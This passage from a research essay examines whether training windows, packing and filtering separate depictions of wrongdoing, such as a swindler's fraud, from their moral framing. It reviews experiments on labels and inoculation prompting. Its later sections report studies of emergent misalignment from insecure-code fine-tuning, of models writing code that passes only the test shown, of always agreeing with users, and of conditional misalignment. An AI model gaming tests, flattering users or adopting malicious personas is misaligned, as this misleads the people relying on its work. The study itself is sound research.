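The chance that a model processes a warning and a later crime together differs greatly between these schedules. If the book is equally likely to come up at any point in training and the warning comes 5,000 tokens before the crime, the shared-window formula gives a chance of about 2.7% under the Instella-MoE schedule and about 90% under the DeepSeek-V4-Flash schedule estimated here. If the warning is 50,000 tokens away, the chances are about 0.7% and at least 23%. The argument that short windows separate vice from judgement is therefore much weaker for a model trained like DeepSeek-V4, unless the two are very far apart.

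### How much of the long-window text is whole books

A long training window can hold many shorter documents instead of one long one. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a final stage of about 100 billion tokens in windows of a million tokens. The developers drew the text from a pool of 188.5 billion tokens in some 21 million documents, an average of about 9,000 tokens each. At that average, a single window would hold more than a hundred documents.

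Developers often fill long windows with material other than books. The long-window data for A.X K1 featured long chains of reasoning and whole code repositories. Instella-MoE's first long-window stage used science PDFs, long web pages, synthetic exercises and some of the earlier short text, a mixture that came from the Olmo project. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mix of 34% long documents and 66% short ones, and Freeburg finds no separate category for books in the pool of long documents.

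Long-document training also includes short text because models can get worse at other tasks without it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture, chosen after a search over possible mixtures, of 50% naturally long documents (including books, research articles and code), 15% synthetic tasks and 35% earlier data. In *TuringLLM*, naturally long text makes up 35% of the long-window data, or about 29 billion tokens, and only part of that text is books.

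Apertus 1.5 allows a more direct estimate. Its long-window data included Institutional Books, a collection of scanned public-domain volumes from Harvard Library. Xu and colleagues report that the 8B model trained on none of these books in the first step, then on 494 million tokens of them at a window length of 65,536, 2.49 billion at 131,072 and 3.22 billion at 262,144. The total of 6.2 billion is about 3% of the long-window tokens and 0.15% of all tokens in the continued training. The PDFs may include other books.

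Many of these books probably didn't fit into one window. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports 242 billion tokens in 983,004 volumes, or about 246,000 tokens per volume. A book of that length needs two windows of 131,072 tokens and barely fits into one of 262,144. Still, 6.2 billion tokens equal about 25,000 volumes of average length, so training on book-length text at large windows is rare but not negligible.

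Models also train on books in their short-window stages. The first Apertus model, described in *Apertus* (2025), trained on Project Gutenberg, the free library of older books, during its main stages. A memoir from that library would have reached the model in about 30 pieces. The developers used Institutional Books in the later long-window stage, but only works published after 1900, which excludes the 1812 Laclos.

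Judging by the public record, books also seem to have become a smaller part of training data. According to Freeburg, they made up about 15% of The Pile, an open collection from 2020, but 4.5% of the data for the first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2% of the Dolma collection in 2024.

### Frames lost before the cutting

A frame may already be missing before the program joins and cuts documents. One reason is that many copies are partial. Websites post sample chapters and favourite scenes, or publish a novel with one chapter per page. A web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, stores each page as its own document. Best-fit packing cannot reunite these pages, and even an unlimited training window would not restore a preface stored in another document. In C4, a widely used web collection, the median document has only 244 tokens by Freeburg's count.

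Cleaning can also remove front matter. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes stripping the headers and footers from Project Gutenberg texts. Those are the library's own notices, and removing only these does no harm, but a program that cuts too much could delete a title page or a preface.

C4's developers kept only lines that ended in a full stop or other closing punctuation. Freeburg points out that this removes most headings. In web copies of *The Newgate Calendar*, such a filter could delete the opening headings and leave the hanging at the end as the only condemnation.

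Removing duplicates can affect which edition of a book stays in the training data. Solar Open 2's developers removed exact copies and documents that matched in meaning. If a similar process treated the two versions of *A Clockwork Orange* as duplicates, the model might train only on the one without the last chapter.

Other filters apply to pieces instead of whole works. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes data preparation for a model that classifies text. When the budget for long documents ran out, the program split the remaining ones into chunks of at most 2,048 or 512 tokens and discarded any chunk no longer than half that limit. A closing reflection of 700 words could be lost this way if it fell in a short last chunk.

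Filters for toxic language could also separate a depiction of vice from its condemnation. A filter that scored the memoir chapter by chapter might delete the chapter about the fraud and keep the one about remorse. A quality filter might do the opposite if it scored the livelier fraud chapter higher. A filter that scored the whole book would keep or drop both chapters together. Nobody appears to have counted how often filtering causes this separation.

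### What developers do not disclose

All of these figures come from developers who publish at least part of their methods. Liu and colleagues note that the training data and methods behind closed models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remain opaque. They add that most open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also incompletely documented. Xpeng, for instance, gives its window lengths and training steps but not the exact proportions of its data sources.

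To apply the shared-window formula to a closed model, an outsider would need to know how many tokens were used at each window length and the rule for placing cuts. To estimate how often the model trained on a whole memoir, they would also need to know how many books were in each training stage and the condition of the copies.

A model's advertised context length doesn't establish how long its training windows were, because a model may accept longer inputs than it trained on. Xpeng trained Turing-20B-A2B on windows of up to 128K tokens, then extended the model's usable context to 512K without further training by adjusting how it encodes position.

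## What the next-token loss gains from a distant judgement

Even when a training window holds both a crime and its condemnation, the model learns to connect them only if that helps it predict some token. A distant judgement changes most predictions very little, which seems to support the separation claim. But the same theory suggests a model can often infer the judgement from the passage itself.

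### Four ways a window can hold a fraud

For a text of n tokens, written x₁ to xₙ, the average next-token loss is

loss = −(1/n) × [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) + … + log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where q(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gives the second token when it has processed the first. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A token that the model thought had a 1 in 2 chance costs 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 8 chance costs 3 bits.

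The next-token loss is a sum with one term per token, all weighted equally. In the swindler's memoir, the terms can be grouped into the losses on the preface, the vineyard fraud and the remorse. The table leaves out everything else in the window.

| What the window holds | Costs that training lowers |
|---|---|
| Preface, then fraud | Preface; fraud given the preface |
| Fraud, then remorse | Fraud; remorse given the fraud |
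| Fraud only, with the preface and remorse in other windows | Fraud; separately, the preface and the remorse |
| Fraud only, from a book that never condemns it | Fraud |

The fraud passage appears in every row, and all 4,000 of its tokens are prediction targets whether the condemnation is next to them, far away or missing. Moving the condemnation closer therefore doesn't stop the model from learning the scheme. To prevent that, a developer would have to delete the passage or exclude its tokens from the loss.

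Only a preface can affect the next-token loss on the passage describing the fraud, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. The model can then learn how descriptions of fraud differ when a warning precedes them, if they do differ.

When the remorse is in the same window as the scheme, the model trains on a different skill, predicting regret from the particular act that prompted it. When the remorse is in another window, the model still trains on the regret, but without the crime in its context. Ding and colleagues give a similar example from news, in which a cut puts an earthquake report in one window and its summary in the next. The summary mentions "Monday morning", so the model has to predict a detail that nothing in its window supports. Similarly, a model that trains on the memoir's last chapter alone has to predict regret towards a widow whose husband does not appear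 in that window. It can learn how regret is expressed, but it gets no practice in working out which acts call for it.

### How later remorse can affect the fraud

Remorse in the same window can also change how the model represents the fraud. To predict the remorse, the model uses attention to draw on its representations of the fraud. Training then adjusts the weights that produced those representations, making the representations more useful for predicting remorse.

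In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, in which an error at one token could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens. A model with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. So most of what the model computed for later use was already useful for predicting the next token. The gap grew with model size, up to the largest model they tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

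*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger effect. On simple children's stories, small models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models still learned grammar about as well as the ordinary ones.

Rofin and colleagues also trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the others. The researchers traced these representations to two sources. The squares mattered for some later moves, and a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that training develops for one position also appears at others.

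A judgement on the vineyard fraud may be similar, as it does little to predict the next word of chapter 5 but helps predict later ones. By analogy, a model would represent the judgement, but less reliably than what the dentist is about to do. The analogy is limited because the remorse in the memoir is 76,000 tokens from the fraud, while the text models in both studies trained on sequences of 64 tokens and the Othello games were no longer than 60 moves.

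### The most a frame can save

The entropy of an evaluative frame limits how much the frame can help predict a passage. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify something unknown. If F is the answer to "does this book condemn the fraud?" and both answers are equally likely, its entropy H(F) is 1 bit.

Suppose one ideal predictor knows F before it starts on the passage T, and another does not. The difference in their average total cost is

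saving = H(T) − H(T | F) = H(F) − H(F | T) ≤ H(F)

The first expression is how much F reduces uncertainty about the passage, and the second is how much the passage reduces uncertainty about F. The two are always equal, and their value is called mutual information. Uncertainty can't be negative, so the saving can't exceed H(F).

A yes-or-no frame therefore saves at most 1 bit over the whole passage, however long the passage is. That is 0.0005 bits per token for a 2,000-token passage and 0.00025 for the 4,000 tokens of the vineyard fraud. The loss of 3.28 in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is about 4.7 bits per token if they used natural logarithms, as is usual, so a saving of 0.0005 bits would be about 0.01% of the loss.

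The limit is an average over many books, so knowing a rare frame can save more bits than the limit in a book that has it. If only 1 in 1,000 fraud stories condemns the fraud, H(F) is 0.011 bits, but knowing about the condemnation could save up to 10 bits in that one story.

A real preface also contains much more than a yes-or-no judgement. The swindler's preface might name the dentist, the town and the vineyard, and each name could reduce the loss by several bits when it first appears in chapter 5. The preface could therefore improve a model's predictions a good deal, with almost none of the improvement coming from the warning. This makes a measured gain from a longer window weak evidence that the model uses the judgement.

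The frame saves exactly as many bits as the passage provides about the frame, so the small gain in the equation may be weaker support for the separation claim than it seems. If knowing the frame saves the full bit, an ideal predictor could tell from chapter 5 alone whether the memoir condemns the fraud. If it saves nothing, chapter 5 contains no information about the judgement, and having the preface in context would not improve any prediction.

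### Why a short window can predict well

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general result. Let I be the mutual information between the past and future of a text, which is the number of bits of information that the text so far gives about the rest. By Proposition 1, the average loss of the best predictor that uses only the last l tokens is at most I/l bits per token higher than that of an ideal predictor that uses the entire past. If I is 400 bits and the window holds 4,096 tokens, the difference is less than 0.1 bits per token.

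The proof divides the text into blocks of l tokens. Whenever the short-memory predictor does worse than the ideal one, the token it predicted badly must carry information about the older text outside its window. That token is now in the window, so the predictor can use this information for the rest of the block. The older text shares only I bits with the future, so the total extra loss over the block can't exceed I. Dividing by l gives the limit on the average extra loss per token.

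One example is a source that repeats a fixed sequence of n zeros and ones forever. Its distant past always stays relevant, but a predictor needs only about the last log n symbols to find its place in the sequence and predict the next one.

Sharan and colleagues see this partly as bad news. They observe that the main message of a story is not in any single short segment, and that a model can miss it and still have a low average error. They conclude that "average error is not a good metric" for such tasks. One alternative they suggest is to score a model only at selected points, much as a question-answering test does. For the memoir, one test question might be why the author visits the dentist's widow.

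The proposition shows only that a good short-memory predictor exists. Building one by counting which token follows each sequence of l tokens would take an amount of text that grows exponentially with l. The proposition also does not show that a model with a long window will ignore the distant text.

The limit is also loose when I is large, as it may be in books. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the mutual information between the two halves of passages from books published before 1919. Over thousands of tokens, this estimate grew as a power of the passage's length. For a whole novel, I could therefore be much larger than 400 bits, and a short window could raise the loss by more. But I includes information about names, places, style and plot as well as moral judgement, and nobody appears to have measured the judgement's share.

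Chen and colleagues also found that two single tokens share less information as the distance between them grows. A single word of blame far from the account of a fraud is therefore weak evidence about any particular word in that account, even if the two halves of the book share a lot of information.

### Recovering a missing frame

The rival claim depends on the passage revealing its frame. Ding and colleagues analysed a simple version of this problem, using invented texts in which the first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token matches the first with probability p > 1/2 and otherwise takes the opposite value. The first token, like a preface, influences everything after it.

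They compare two idealised models with unlimited training data. Model A trains on whole sequences. Model B trains on sequences with the first token cut off, so it has to infer the missing token from the visible ones. The odds that the missing token was 0 are

(p / (1 − p)) raised to the power (number of zeros − number of ones)

If the first two visible tokens are both 0, the odds are 81 to 1 when p is 0.9 and about 1.5 to 1 when p is 0.55.

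Ding and colleagues then test both models on whole sequences. Model B treats the first token as one more clue, with no special role. By their formula, with p at 0.9, model B's loss is 7.7% higher than model A's on the first prediction and about 0.1% higher on the tenth. With p at 0.6, the gap is 1.9% on the first and still 1.5% on the tenth. The missing token matters less once the visible tokens have revealed it, which takes longer when the clues are weak.

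This example also shows that the 1-bit limit applies only to ideal predictors. With p at 0.9, a model too crude to use any earlier tokens would have a loss of 1 bit per token. If it were given the first token, its loss would fall to 0.47 bits per token, which would save more than 1 bit in total after two tokens. A preface may similarly reduce a weak model's loss more than that of a strong model that can infer the judgement without it.

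The same arithmetic applies to chapter 5 of the memoir. Suppose a model starts with even odds between "cautionary tale" and "boast", and each sentence favours "cautionary tale" by only 1.1 to 1. After 50 sentences, the odds are 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117 to 1. At 20 words a sentence, that is a third of the way through the chapter. Giving the model the right answer at that point would reduce its total loss over the rest of the chapter by only about 0.07 bits on average.

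The example assumes that the sentences are independent clues that all point the same way. In practice, sentences by one author share a tone, so 50 of them might amount to only ten independent clues, which would make the odds 2.6 to 1. The odds would also be 2.6 to 1 if all 50 were independent but 30 favoured "cautionary tale" and 20 favoured "boast" by equal amounts.

Misleading clues add up in the same way. If the jokes in chapter 5 make each sentence favour "boast" by 1.1 to 1, the model will be just as confident, but wrong. In Letter 81 of Laclos's *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, it would have to distinguish Merteuil's pride from the novel's attitude to her.

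The model also has to learn what the clues mean. To learn that a detail such as the dentist's thirty years of saving suggests a cautionary tale, it needs other texts in which similar details appear in the same window as a condemnation. Short documents such as the entries in *The Newgate Calendar* could provide them. Without such texts, a model might still learn to tell two styles of fraud story apart, but not which one tends to end in remorse. The rival claim therefore requires enough shorter texts that fit in a window, even if some books don't.

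Even then, the model can infer only what type of judgement the author makes. It may infer from Chapter 5 that the author regrets the fraud, but it can't infer that the author visited the widow after leaving prison.

### A guarantee for long-range structure

A model with a low average loss may also have learned the long-range structure of a text. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, under certain conditions, minimising the next-token loss produces a model whose longer passages are also hard to tell from real text.

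The proof uses distinguishers, which are tests that take the text so far and the next k tokens and output 0 or 1. For example, one might output 1 whenever the memoir's last chapter boasts about the vineyard. A distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over every position in the document. According to the theorem, if a model is large enough and has the lowest loss possible for its size, no distinguisher up to a chosen size has an advantage above a chosen value, ε. The required model size depends on k, ε and the size of the distinguisher, but not on the length of the document.

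The proof works by contradiction. Suppose some distinguisher has an advantage of a. Lowering the probability of the continuations it flags would then reduce the model's loss by at least a²/4k per token, and a slightly larger network could make this change. So if no slightly larger network can reduce the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists, and the developer can rule it out without finding or even thinking of it.

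This supports the rival claim, because it means that next-token training can teach a model to follow a fraud with suitable remorse many pages later. The conditions are demanding, however:

- The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Most current models are transformers.
- The training must find the lowest loss possible for a network of the chosen size. Real training only approximates this.
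- The loss is the expected loss over the true distribution of documents. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a real model would need.
- The distinguisher must itself be a recurrent network of limited size and running time. A judgement too subtle for such a network falls outside the guarantee.
- The guaranteed model may be very slow, because the limit on its running time grows exponentially with k.

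The theorem also assumes that the model can use everything earlier in the document. If a developer cuts the memoir into 30 pieces, each piece is in effect a separate document, and the theorem covers only the structure within each piece.

Averaging over positions further weakens the guarantee for rare events. Suppose the memoir's remorse takes up 1,200 of its 120,000 tokens, or 1%. A distinguisher that outputs 1 only in that part has an advantage of at most about 0.01. If ε is 0.05, a model could replace every expression of remorse with boasting and still meet the theorem's standard. Lowering ε to 0.005 would rule this out, but the theorem's limit on the model's size grows with 1/ε⁴, so that limit would become 10,000 times larger. A smaller model might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

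### Why a small average gain does not mean no learning

A model can learn a frame that saves only 0.0005 bits per token on average, because the saving may be concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose the last chapter contains the words "When I think of the vineyard I feel", and having the fraud in context raises the model's probability for "ashamed" from 0.1 to 0.8. That saves 3 bits on one token, or 0.000025 bits per token averaged over the whole memoir. Despite the small average, a probability of 0.1 is a large error on that token, and training adjusts the weights in response. If many other books call for a similar adjustment, the effects can add up.

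Wu and colleagues show that a model can learn to compute values it rarely needs. In their artificial task, a model could compute a certain value at each position and store it for later. In one version, each position had only a 1% chance of needing the stored values from the ten positions before it, so about 90% of the stored values were never used. The ordinary model still learned to compute them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. However, the stored values in this task were decisive whenever the model needed them, and a faint moral cue may not be.

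A model can also make serious errors when its average loss is very low. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues theoretically that a model can make confident mistakes on a text while its average loss on that text comes arbitrarily close to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes several experimental studies in which the average loss on long texts didn't match how well models understood them. In work by Fang and colleagues that the survey covers, loss did match understanding when they counted only the tokens that depend on the context.

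The clearest example comes from Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated texts from 32 artificial grammars, using five yes-or-no choices to select the grammar for each text. One model's training texts never included these choices. Half of another model's training texts began with a label that gave all five, much as a preface explains what follows.

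On texts without labels, the two models had almost identical losses, even at individual positions. At position 5, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with them. But when Higuchi and colleagues gave the models the first five tokens of a text to complete, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, and the model trained with them never did. With the first 50 tokens, the figures were 83% and 82%.

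The labels made a large difference that comparing losses alone would not have revealed, and for short prompts the difference was harmful. The model trained with labels was also worse at inferring the grammar from a few tokens, probably because the label often provided the answer and the model had less need to learn to infer it.

These grammars were artificial, and the labels had no moral meaning. But if prefaces work in a similar way, a model often trained on stories preceded by warnings could become worse at recognising a cautionary tale from its first few sentences.

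## Experiments that move, repeat or remove a label

Higuchi and colleagues always put their labels at the front of a text. Other researchers have put labels at the end or after every sentence, and some have trained a model with a label and then tested it without one. Labels such as document numbers and quality scores are crude substitutes for a preface or a chapter of remorse, but researchers can move, copy or delete them without changing the rest of the text.

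### One label for many facts

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to name the document where it had learned a fact. They generated 100,000 documents, each with a few facts about two to four invented people. One document gives Lora Johnston's employer, Isaiah Brown's date of birth and Kyle Goodwin's university. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first letters of the surnames. The documents average 57 tokens, so an identifier is never far from its facts.

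The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on several versions of these documents. One version had no identifiers. In the others, the identifier came at the start of each document, at the end, or after every sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the right identifier, and tested them on the other half.

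Models trained with a single identifier at the start or end of each document learned the facts but could not reliably match a fact to its document. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

Khalifa and colleagues think the model links a single identifier to the document as a whole. When the identifier comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from all the facts together, but a test question contains only one of them. Repeating the identifier trains the model to predict it after each fact. Shuffling the sentences of each document was also necessary.

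A single identifier at the end worked reasonably well in only one case, when the researchers trained a model to answer the question, recite the rest of the document and only then give the identifier. This recreated the context in which the identifier had appeared during training. A model might similarly recall a memoirist's remorse after reconstructing the text that leads up to it, but not from a bare description of the scheme. That would be harder than reciting a few sentences, because the remorse in the swindler's memoir is 76,000 tokens from the vineyard fraud.

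Both remedies have drawbacks. Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Reciting slows both training and answering. Putting the identifier at the start also made the model's predictions worse, and the model trained this way answered questions much less accurately than the others. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to depend on an identifier before the facts, and the test questions didn't include one.

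These results show that a model can fail to connect a label to what it describes even when the two are only a few dozen tokens apart. But an identifier is nearly arbitrary. A model can't infer from general knowledge that Lora Johnston's employer belongs with "bro-goo-aus-joh", whereas it can work out from other texts that selling a vineyard that doesn't exist is fraud. The experiment is therefore more like a test of whether a model learns how one particular author came to regard the scheme than a test of whether it learns that the scheme is wrong.

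### Labels on every piece of a split document

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on real educational web pages, using longer windows of 4,096 tokens. They put a label before or after the text. When a document was too long for one window, they attached the label to every piece.

They tried three kinds of label. One was the page's web address. Another was a score for educational quality, written with either one digit (3, 4 or 5) or two (25 to 50). The third was a description of the topic and format, either chosen from a fixed set of 576 combinations or worded freely. The table gives average scores on nine tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

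| Label | Placed first | Placed last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, one digit | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 types | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

With the web address or the two-digit score placed first, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. With the free description placed first, it needed 80 billion. The coarse labels saved no tokens when placed first, but with the one-digit score at the end of the text, a model matched the unlabeled baseline after 80 billion tokens.

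The one-digit score is the closest comparison to a moral verdict such as "this was wrong", which is also a coarse label. When the score comes before the text, it only provides context, and Fan and colleagues left it out of the loss. The model has to predict the score when it comes after the text, which may lead the model to represent the text's quality while processing it. Remorse that follows a fraud might have a similar effect on how the model represents the fraud. But the gain is only 0.4 points, and none of the nine tests measures moral judgement.

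Finer labels were not always better when placed at the end of a document. The model with two-digit scores learned to predict them very accurately but gained almost nothing on the tests. Fan and colleagues suspect that it specialised too much in the scoring task.

The results also fit the limits on how much a frame can reduce the loss. A label with three values can reduce an ideal predictor's total loss by at most 1.6 bits, and one with 26 values by at most 4.7 bits, or about 0.001 bits per token over a full window. Fan and colleagues found no clear relation between a label's benefit and the training loss. The web address was an exception because it visibly lowered the loss, probably by letting the model copy words from the address into its predictions.

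Some of the benefit didn't require information in the label. When the researchers put the same five meaningless tokens before each document, the model still reached an average of 47.1. Its attention to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents, so it had learned something about quality from the text itself. This supports the rival claim, at least for a property as general as quality.

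Fan and colleagues labeled every piece of a split document, which avoided the problem of a distant preface. They didn't train a model with only the first piece labeled, so their results don't show how much the repetition mattered. Repeating a 30-token warning in every 4,096-token window would take up only 0.7% of the text, compared with the 80% increase that Khalifa and colleagues needed to label every sentence.

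### Facts that come late in a document

A judgement in a last chapter may also be hard to recall because it comes late in the document. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on invented biographies and on the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. They moved the first sentence of each document to a later position in some versions and asked questions about it. The later the sentence came, the fewer questions the models answered correctly.

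On the unaltered film articles, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 40.9% of questions about the first sentence, 6.3% about the second, and 10.7% about the sixth and later ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.3%, 27.2% and 22.8%. Later sentences may contain harder facts, so the test with moved sentences is better evidence that position affects accuracy.

The models had learned the later sentences, and could reproduce the training documents almost perfectly when given the text from the beginning. But they predicted a late sentence much worse when the sentences before it were missing. Saito and colleagues conclude that a model learns to use all the preceding text as a cue, and a question doesn't provide that cue. Doubling the length of training helped mainly with the first sentence.

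Replacing some input tokens with random ones during training made the models less dependent on exact wording. It raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 40.9% to 60.1% on the first sentence and from 10.7% to 21.3% on the last group. Training on rephrased copies also helped, though less for late sentences.

If the same thing happens in books, a model could memorise the memoirist's remorse but produce it only after text that resembles the last chapter, and not when asked about the vineyard. However, the documents in this study were only a few sentences long, and the models trained on them many times. Study guides also restate the morals of famous books, so the effect of position should be strongest for obscure books.

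### Tags that change how much a model learns

A label may affect what a model learns from the text after it, even if the model can't recall the label. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. Other training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question whose answer was that xyz was a queen.

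The researchers tagged each definition with one of two random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

The difference was small but consistent across 20 training runs. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so a label can change how much a model later relies on a text without changing how well it predicts that text.

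When the words came in the order alias, tag, entity, the reliable tag helped the model answer direct questions about whom an alias stood for. When the tag came last, it made no difference to those questions and had a weaker effect on the others. By the time the model reached the tag, it had already predicted the entity, "Cleopatra". Similarly, when remorse follows a fraud in a document, the model has already predicted the fraud by the time it reaches the remorse.

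Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations while it answered a question about an alias. When the tag was at the front of the definitions, the classifier did no better than guessing, even though the tag had changed what the model learned. A preface might likewise change what a model learns from chapter 5 even if the model can't report that the preface condemned the scheme.

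For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did better on direct questions when definitions carried a completely new tag than when they carried the reliable one. The difference reversed when the researchers combined the two stages into one.

These tags also differ from a moral frame in a more basic way. The unreliable tag marked statements that were useless for predicting the answers, so relying on them less helped the model. Condemning fraud doesn't make a description of it inaccurate. The steps in chapter 5 are equally useful for predicting the next story about an investment swindle whether or not the author is ashamed of them, so training gives the model no similar reason to discount them.

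Even a plain statement that a text is false has a limited effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents that present invented facts as true. In some versions, every document began with a disclaimer that its content was false, and a longer disclaimer specified which parts. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimer. Yet the disclaimers weakened the models' belief only in egregious facts, and training on the documents still increased belief. A preface that rejects a text may therefore fail even when it comes directly before the text.

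### Prompts that request the bad behaviour

Two teams tried something odder, using the frame to request the behaviour they wanted to prevent. Both published in October 2025 and called the method inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) started with a harmless example, rewriting answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers picked up both traits. The team then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the tests. The model trained this way answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

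A repeat of this experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training with the Spanish instruction, the model gave 35% or 75% of its answers in capitalised English, depending on the wording of the test prompt. After training without it, the figures were 1% and 2%.

The main application was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They found that models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. When tested without that instruction, the models rarely behaved badly in unrelated conversations, but they still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the model as writing code with subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that left out the errors did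 not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. A model that already expects malicious code gives its tokens a higher probability, so the loss is lower and there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

Whether an instruction limits the spread of what a model learns depends on what the model already associates with that instruction. In one test, the researchers first trained a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". The prompt "You are Alice" then kept the effects of later training on German answers from spreading to Bob, but it didn't do so when the first stage was skipped. A preface could presumably reduce surprise in the same way only if the model had already learned from other books what usually follows such prefaces.

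In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four tasks. For each task, they compared how strongly different instructions produced the fault before training with how well the same instructions prevented it when used in training. The last column gives the correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Task | Fault in the training answers | Instruction added in training | Correlation |
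|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Code passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience always bring a high score | Reviews about ambience score higher | 0.90 |
| Checking a user's maths | The model always agrees | Behave as if the solution is correct | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Replies are abusive | Write a mean, disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

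Suitable instructions reduced the fault in all four tasks. In the coding task, every training answer used this cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the model wrote correct solutions more often than before fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on one programming language, worked much worse, as did ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time.

The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Early results also suggested that longer training can weaken the protection, possibly because the model stops following the instruction in its original sense.

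### The same code with an innocent reason

In a comparison by Betley and colleagues, the user explains that the insecure code is for teaching, which removes the apparent malice. The models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

This looks like evidence that a frame can change the moral lesson a model learns from the same conduct. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with the explanation wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without it. The frame affected what else the models learned, but not their ability to write insecure code. A preface next to the vineyard fraud would probably also leave the model's knowledge of the fraud intact.

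The bad behaviour hadn't disappeared completely. When Tan and colleagues added the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the test prompt, the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. The models had learned to limit the behaviour to contexts that resembled their training.

A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), confirms this pattern in models fine-tuned on data that can lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might have. Models trained with that prompt identified as Hitler 90% of the time when it was present and never when it was absent. Without a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation), they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation.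 With some other test prompts, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%.

Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar dependence as a defect, because their model needed the identifier at the start to recall the facts. Inoculation deliberately uses this dependence. This suggests that a model trained on the memoir with the preface in the context window might tell fraud stories less readily by default, but more readily after an opening that resembles the preface.

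### A simple model of what carries over

Wichers and colleagues propose a formula for how much a trait, such as agreeing with everything the user says, increases when the training prompt is absent:

increase = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt produced before training)

The factor k measures how much of the change carries over from the training prompt to ordinary use. If k is 1, all of it does. The formula assumes that training brings the trait exactly to the level in the data whenever the training prompt is present.

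Suppose k is 1, the training data show a trait at 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the model starts at 10. Training without a prompt raises the trait by 80 points. If a prompt had already raised it to 70 before training, only 20 points would remain to be learned, and the model would end up at 30 in ordinary use. A prompt that produced the full 90 would prevent any increase.

To check k, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers with pairs of traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and rated the results for eight traits. In 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower when the changes were large.

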